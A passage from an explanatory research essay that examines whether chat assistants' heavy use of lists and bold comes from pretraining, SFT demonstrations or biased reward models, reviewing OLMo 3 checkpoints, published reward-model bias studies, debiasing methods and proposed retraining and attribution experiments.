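The RL-Zero models go directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations or preference pairs. If RL-Zero-Math uses more lists than the base model on identical prompts, then rewarding correct answers to maths problems was enough to make lists more common, without SFT or raters.

The developers trained four OLMo 3 versions from the same starting point, for maths, code, instruction following and a general mixture, each with about 105,000 prompts. Differences between them must therefore come from the prompts, the rewards or chance. The checker for the instruction-following version may reward requested formatting, so a tester could see whether that version also formats more when nobody asks. The developers also made two OLMo 3.1 versions, for maths and code, which they trained for more steps. If lists were even more common in these, that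 would strengthen the case that RLVR was responsible.

RL-Zero can't show how much raters contribute, because maths and code checkers don't score layout. The general version needs checking before anyone treats it as free of rater reward, because a model judge may have scored the prompts that have no checkable answer. A tester also can't measure the effect of SFT by subtracting RL-Zero's rate from Instruct's, because Instruct has been through two rounds of SFT and one of DPO, and each stage changes the model that the next stage trains.

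A negative result would also be weak evidence if the base model seldom writes lists, because the same reinforcement learning might have a large effect once SFT has made lists common. Karouzos and colleagues found that RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, while Think kept 38% and Instruct 34%. In creative writing, RL-Zero lost almost no diversity, and a model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero may therefore format answers to open-ended requests much as the base model does simply because its training hardly affected how it responds to them.

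The base model may also already have been influenced by chatbot text. After the main pretraining run on 6 trillion tokens, the developers trained OLMo 3 on another 100 billion tokens from a specialised mix, which may contain assistant-style answers, as with OLMo 2.

### When a habit first appears at SFT

If the base model uses lists in 15% of its answers, and both Instruct-SFT and the demonstrations it was trained on use them in 60%, the demonstrations are very likely the immediate cause of the increase. But GPT-4.1 wrote some of those demonstrations, so the preferences of OpenAI's raters may be an indirect cause, even if OLMo's own preference pairs had no effect.

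Comparing OLMo checkpoints can't confirm or rule this out, because the relevant training was done on GPT-4.1. Sorting the demonstrations by source would at least narrow down where the habit came from. If, on similar questions, 80% of GPT-4.1's answers contained lists and 40% of the answers from other sources did, a large part of the habit would have come through GPT-4.1.

The formatting habit could also ultimately come from pretraining, if the base model could already write lists but seldom started one. Researchers can check for this with the test described earlier, in which the base model continues from the first few words of an assistant's answer.

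Knowing the stage at which a habit changed also doesn't show which training examples caused the change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied a different behaviour, how well models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In two models with a checkpoint for each stage, this changed during SFT. To test whether labelled examples could cause such a change, Laubrock fine-tuned models on data that were identical except for 2,000 added judgements of news texts, all correctly labelled. The models got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. A small group of demonstrations could likewise have a large effect on formatting, and the effect could differ between kinds of request. Counting lists across the whole SFT dataset would not reveal this.

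## Changing the data or the reward and retraining

Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage a habit grew, but not whether training favoured the formatting itself or something that came with it. Researchers can test this by retraining the model with only one thing changed, such as the layout of the demonstrations. If the two models differ more than repeated runs of the same recipe do, the change caused the difference.

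The rater-reward account has the best evidence of this kind, most of it from *From Lists to Emojis*.

### Do raters and reward models favour formatting?

Zhang and colleagues first counted formatting in answers that people or GPT-4 had preferred or rejected. The human preferences come from about 50,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users judge two models side by side. GPT-4's preferences come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which it compares other models' answers with its own.

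| | People: preferred | People: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Bold | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Words per answer | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |

If whether one answer had a list didn't depend on whether the other did, the human figures would mean that the answer with a list won about 58% of the pairs in which only one had a list. But the preferred answers were also 20% longer, and stronger models may use more lists, so these votes don't show that people chose an answer for its layout. The abstract includes links and emojis among the formats that human evaluators favour, but according to the analysis, people don't share GPT-4's preference for either.

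The evidence about models is stronger because Zhang and colleagues held the content constant. For each device, they took 200 answers that used it, made a copy of each without it, and had preference models compare the two versions. A model with no preference for the device would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
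| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

(The paper's own breakdown into wins, ties and losses gives 71% for GPT-4 on lists.) All five favoured bold, but they differed on emojis and links. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX, but a stronger one for lists.

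These win rates measure how often a model scores the formatted version higher, not by how much. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which FsfairX scored a false but well-formatted answer at −3.0312 and a correct plain one at −3.0468. By the reward formula given earlier, this gap would multiply the odds of the formatted answer by about 1.2 if β were 0.1, but by almost 5 if β were 0.01. Predicting a reward model's effect on an assistant therefore requires the score difference as well as the win rate.

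*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of how reward models and human raters judge structure. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add structure, then rewrote that version to remove the added structure, so that both versions would carry any side effects of rewriting. Reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of cases, and the majority of three human raters chose it about as often.

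That is far above the 57% for Markdown in *Judging the Judges*, perhaps partly because Bharadwaj and colleagues told the raters to "pay close attention to the content and formatting". The rewrites may also have organised the material better, which would make them preferable on any screen.

### How few biased pairs it takes

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether preference data can make a reward model favor formatting. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset scored by GPT-4, and deleted every pair that contained the formatting device being tested. They added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except for the device, and labelled the formatted answer as better.

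| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested alone | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the first step for bold could be noise. The first step for lists is too large to be noise, and it took at most about 100 added pairs.

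This is an unusually strong intervention, however, because the two answers were otherwise identical, so the reward model could learn to predict the label only from the list. In ordinary data the better-formatted answer also differs in content, and a similar number of pairs would probably have a much smaller effect.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers had used to train all four reward models in the study. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. To test whether different data would weaken the models' preference for structure, they fine-tuned the models on 250 ordinary examples and 750 new pairs in which the preferred answer was plain and GPT-4o had rewritten the rejected one with more structure. The preference for structure fell by 10 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 20.2 to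 a rise of 0.2. Disagreement with the human raters rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Both changes could be due to chance. If people really do prefer structured answers, a reward model that ignores structure will predict their preferences less accurately.

### From a biased reward to a formatted answer

The simplest way to apply a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the assistant's weights unchanged. The assistant writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues did this with the chat version of Llama 3 8B and a reward model that they had biased towards both bold and lists. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

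Next they used DPO to train four assistants, each on answers ranked by a different reward model. Bold and lists increased in all four runs, including the one whose reward model had seen no pairs containing either. The increase was larger for the formatting devices that the researchers had planted in the reward model's data. This comparison is the main evidence that the reward affects formatting, because the runs used the same starting model and prompts and differed only in the reward.

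The largest changes came from a starting checkpoint that rarely used bold. In these runs the reward model favoured both devices:

| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO on one fixed set of answers | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |

PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and iterative DPO both score new answers as the model changes, so a model that has started to use more bold soon gets rewarded for using even more. Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of a list by 3.4 and the odds of bold by about 99. The share of answers with bold rose from one in 270 to more than one in four, so the training came closer to introducing a habit than to amplifying one.

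Such a large multiplier is possible partly because the researchers reset the reference model after each round, so the drift penalty restarted from zero. Three rounds that each multiplied the odds by 4.6 would be enough to reach it.

None of these later runs used a neutral reward, so they don't show how much bold would have appeared anyway. A model from another group, RLHFlow, is a rough comparison. It started from the same SFT checkpoint and went through iterative DPO, with a reward model trained on a larger collection of ordinary preference data. It used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. Nobody had planted a bias in that data, so ordinary preferences can apparently have an effect this large.

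This evidence shows that preference judgements can produce a formatting habit, but not that they did so in ChatGPT or Claude. A commercial model might have used lists in most of its answers before anyone judged which answers were better, and its developer's reward might have been neutral towards lists or even penalised them. To find out, the developer would have to change the reward in its own training process and retrain the model.

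### Reward models that ignore formatting

An experiment with a neutral reward needs a reward model that scores content normally and ignores layout. Deleting every formatted pair is a poor way to get one. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, they lost 57% of their data, and the reward model became worse at judging safety and reasoning.

As an alternative, they gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. The win rate for bold fell from 89.0% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

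Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, reached 51.2% and 52.0% with a penalty that can also catch nonlinear relationships. This is not an independent replication, because they used Zhang and colleagues' recipe for planting the bias, and their figures for the untreated model and the earlier method match that paper's to the decimal. Their own reward model did start from a newer Llama, however. They trained assistants only with rewards corrected for length. One assistant averaged 679 tokens per answer, compared with 754 for the baseline. Nobody has yet reported a similar result for lists.

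In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) suppressed formatting signals inside finished reward models. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one plain, and looked for internal features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. They then switched off ten of these features in each of six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on test pairs where the worse answer had the better formatting.

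Shinoda and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment. They suppressed neurons linked to five kinds of style, including bold, in two reward models, then used the models' new rankings to train Llama and Gemma assistants with DPO. But they evaluated them by win rate, benchmark score and length, which would not reveal a change in the assistants' use of bold. There may have been no such change, because suppressing the neurons did not alter the reward models' accuracy on test pairs that differed in bold.

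Any supposedly neutral reward model should be checked on pairs like these. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a useful, harder test alongside two existing benchmarks for superficial bias. The test is built from real Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much Markdown.

### A two-by-two experiment

Demonstrations and reward can both produce lists, so the most informative experiment varies both. The researcher trains four models from one base model, using formatted or stripped demonstrations and a format-sensitive or neutral reward. These list rates are invented:

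| | Neutral reward | Format-sensitive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped demonstrations | 8% | 20% |
| Formatted demonstrations | 55% | 80% |

The 8% in the first cell comes from neither cause under test. It would reflect pretraining text, or lists that survived the stripping.

Measured in odds, the reward has nearly the same effect in both rows. It multiplies the odds by 2.9 when the demonstrations are plain (from 0.087 to 0.25) and by 3.3 when they are formatted (from 1.22 to 4). In percentages, it seems to work twice as well on a model that already uses lists, because it adds 25 points there and 12 when the demonstrations are plain. If the reward had added 12 points in both rows, the last cell would have been 67% instead of 80%. If it had multiplied the odds by 2.9 in both, the cell would have been 78%. So 11 of the 13 extra points come from measuring in percentages, and only 2 come from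 a stronger effect on the formatted model.

Even those 2 points would be hard to confirm. With 500 independent answers per model, the ratio of the two factors is 1.14, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.8. Training runs also vary by chance, so the researcher should train several copies of each model before claiming that the causes reinforce each other. The main effects are much easier to detect. In this example, formatting the demonstrations multiplies the odds by 14 to 16, far more than the reward does.

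The details of the design matter:

- **Stripping.** Deleting the symbols leaves short labelled lines that still look like a list, so a model has to rewrite the lists as prose. It should rewrite the formatted set too, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, or the two sets will differ in wording as well as layout.
- **Reward.** Using one reward model for both columns, with its formatting features suppressed in one of them, keeps its judgement of content as similar as possible.
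- **Checks during training.** The researcher should measure the score gap on matched pairs made from the current model's answers, because a reward that was neutral at the start may not stay neutral as the answers change.

Swapping whole datasets is easier but less informative. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same SFT checkpoints on five public preference datasets with identical settings to see which gave the best benchmark scores. Counting lists in the resulting models' answers would show whether the choice of dataset affects formatting, but the datasets also differ in their prompts (maths makes up 29% of one and 17% of another). The researchers also scored every pair with FsfairX and used the scores to build a new mixture, which may have inherited some of FsfairX's preference for bold.

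### Showing raters raw or rendered text

Researchers can separate raters' opinion of lists from their opinion of asterisks by adding the earlier comparison of rendered and raw text to the two-by-two experiment. They randomly assign each rater to a tool that shows either rendered or raw text, then train a reward model on each group's ratings. These two reward models replace the single one in the format-sensitive column, so the experiment produces six models instead of four.

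Em dashes serve as a control because they look the same in both tools. Both groups should favour or reject them equally, and a difference would mean that the groups weren't comparable. The gap between the groups should be largest for tables, which are hard to read as raw text, and smaller for bold. If the gap is the same for every formatting device, something other than legibility is probably responsible.

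The test needs more judgements than most published comparisons have. Each group would have to judge about 1,600 pairs to give the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues had 100 pairs for structure and don't say whether their raters saw rendered text, so their result can't be assigned to either condition.

### Tracing a list back to training examples

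Retraining a large model even four times is expensive. Training-data attribution is a cheaper substitute that estimates which examples made an output more likely. A small training step on example z changes the model's preference for a list over prose by roughly

η ∇[log p(list) − log p(prose)] · ∇log p(z)

η is the step size, and ∇ is the direction of weight change that would raise the quantity after it fastest. If the two directions are similar, training on z made a list more likely. Each example's score is the sum of its values across several saved checkpoints. Without subtracting log p(prose), the highest-scoring examples for a question about sleep would tend to be articles about sleep, whatever their layout.

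The scores can mislead when many examples contribute to the same habit. If 10,000 demonstrations contain lists, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a tiny score even if together they explain the whole habit. Adding their scores helps, but the formula holds only for small changes, and removing 10,000 examples is a large one.

The method also finds causes only in the data it searches. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and the human judgements were used earlier, to train the reward model. A search of the assistant's training examples would find its own bulleted answers but not the raters' judgements.

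Researchers can test an attribution method by adding training examples known to cause a behavior and checking whether the method identifies them. Zhang and colleagues added biased pairs amounting to 0.70% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most. If a method doesn't rank those pairs near the top as causes of a reward model's preference for bold, it shouldn't be trusted with a real dataset. Researchers can also remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain a small model, and compare it with one trained without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

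A plain text search of the training data for phrases from an answer takes even fewer resources, but it is nearly useless here. A hyphen at the start of a line matches an enormous number of documents, and a match doesn't show that the document influenced the answer.

### What outsiders can do without the weights

Someone with only API access can still try best-of-n sampling. They collect, say, 16 answers to each question and pick the best with an open reward model, first as released and then with its formatting features suppressed. If only the released version favours lists, a reward of that kind would push this assistant towards lists. The test provides no evidence about the reward the assistant's developer used, and it can't detect an effect on questions where every answer contains a list.

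If a provider sells fine-tuning, a customer can train the model on unformatted example responses and see how quickly the lists disappear. This measures how easily new data can override the habit, but it can't show where the habit came from, because every run starts from the finished model. To find where it came from, an outsider would have to run the two-by-two experiment on an open model such as OLMo, and the result would apply to the commercial model only by analogy.

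Developers could answer the question without releasing their weights. OpenAI's report on the goblins gave the share of audited datasets in which the reward favoured creature words. A similar report on lists would need only the list rate in the demonstrations, the list rates before and after preference training, and the average difference in the reward model's scores between matched answers with and without a list.
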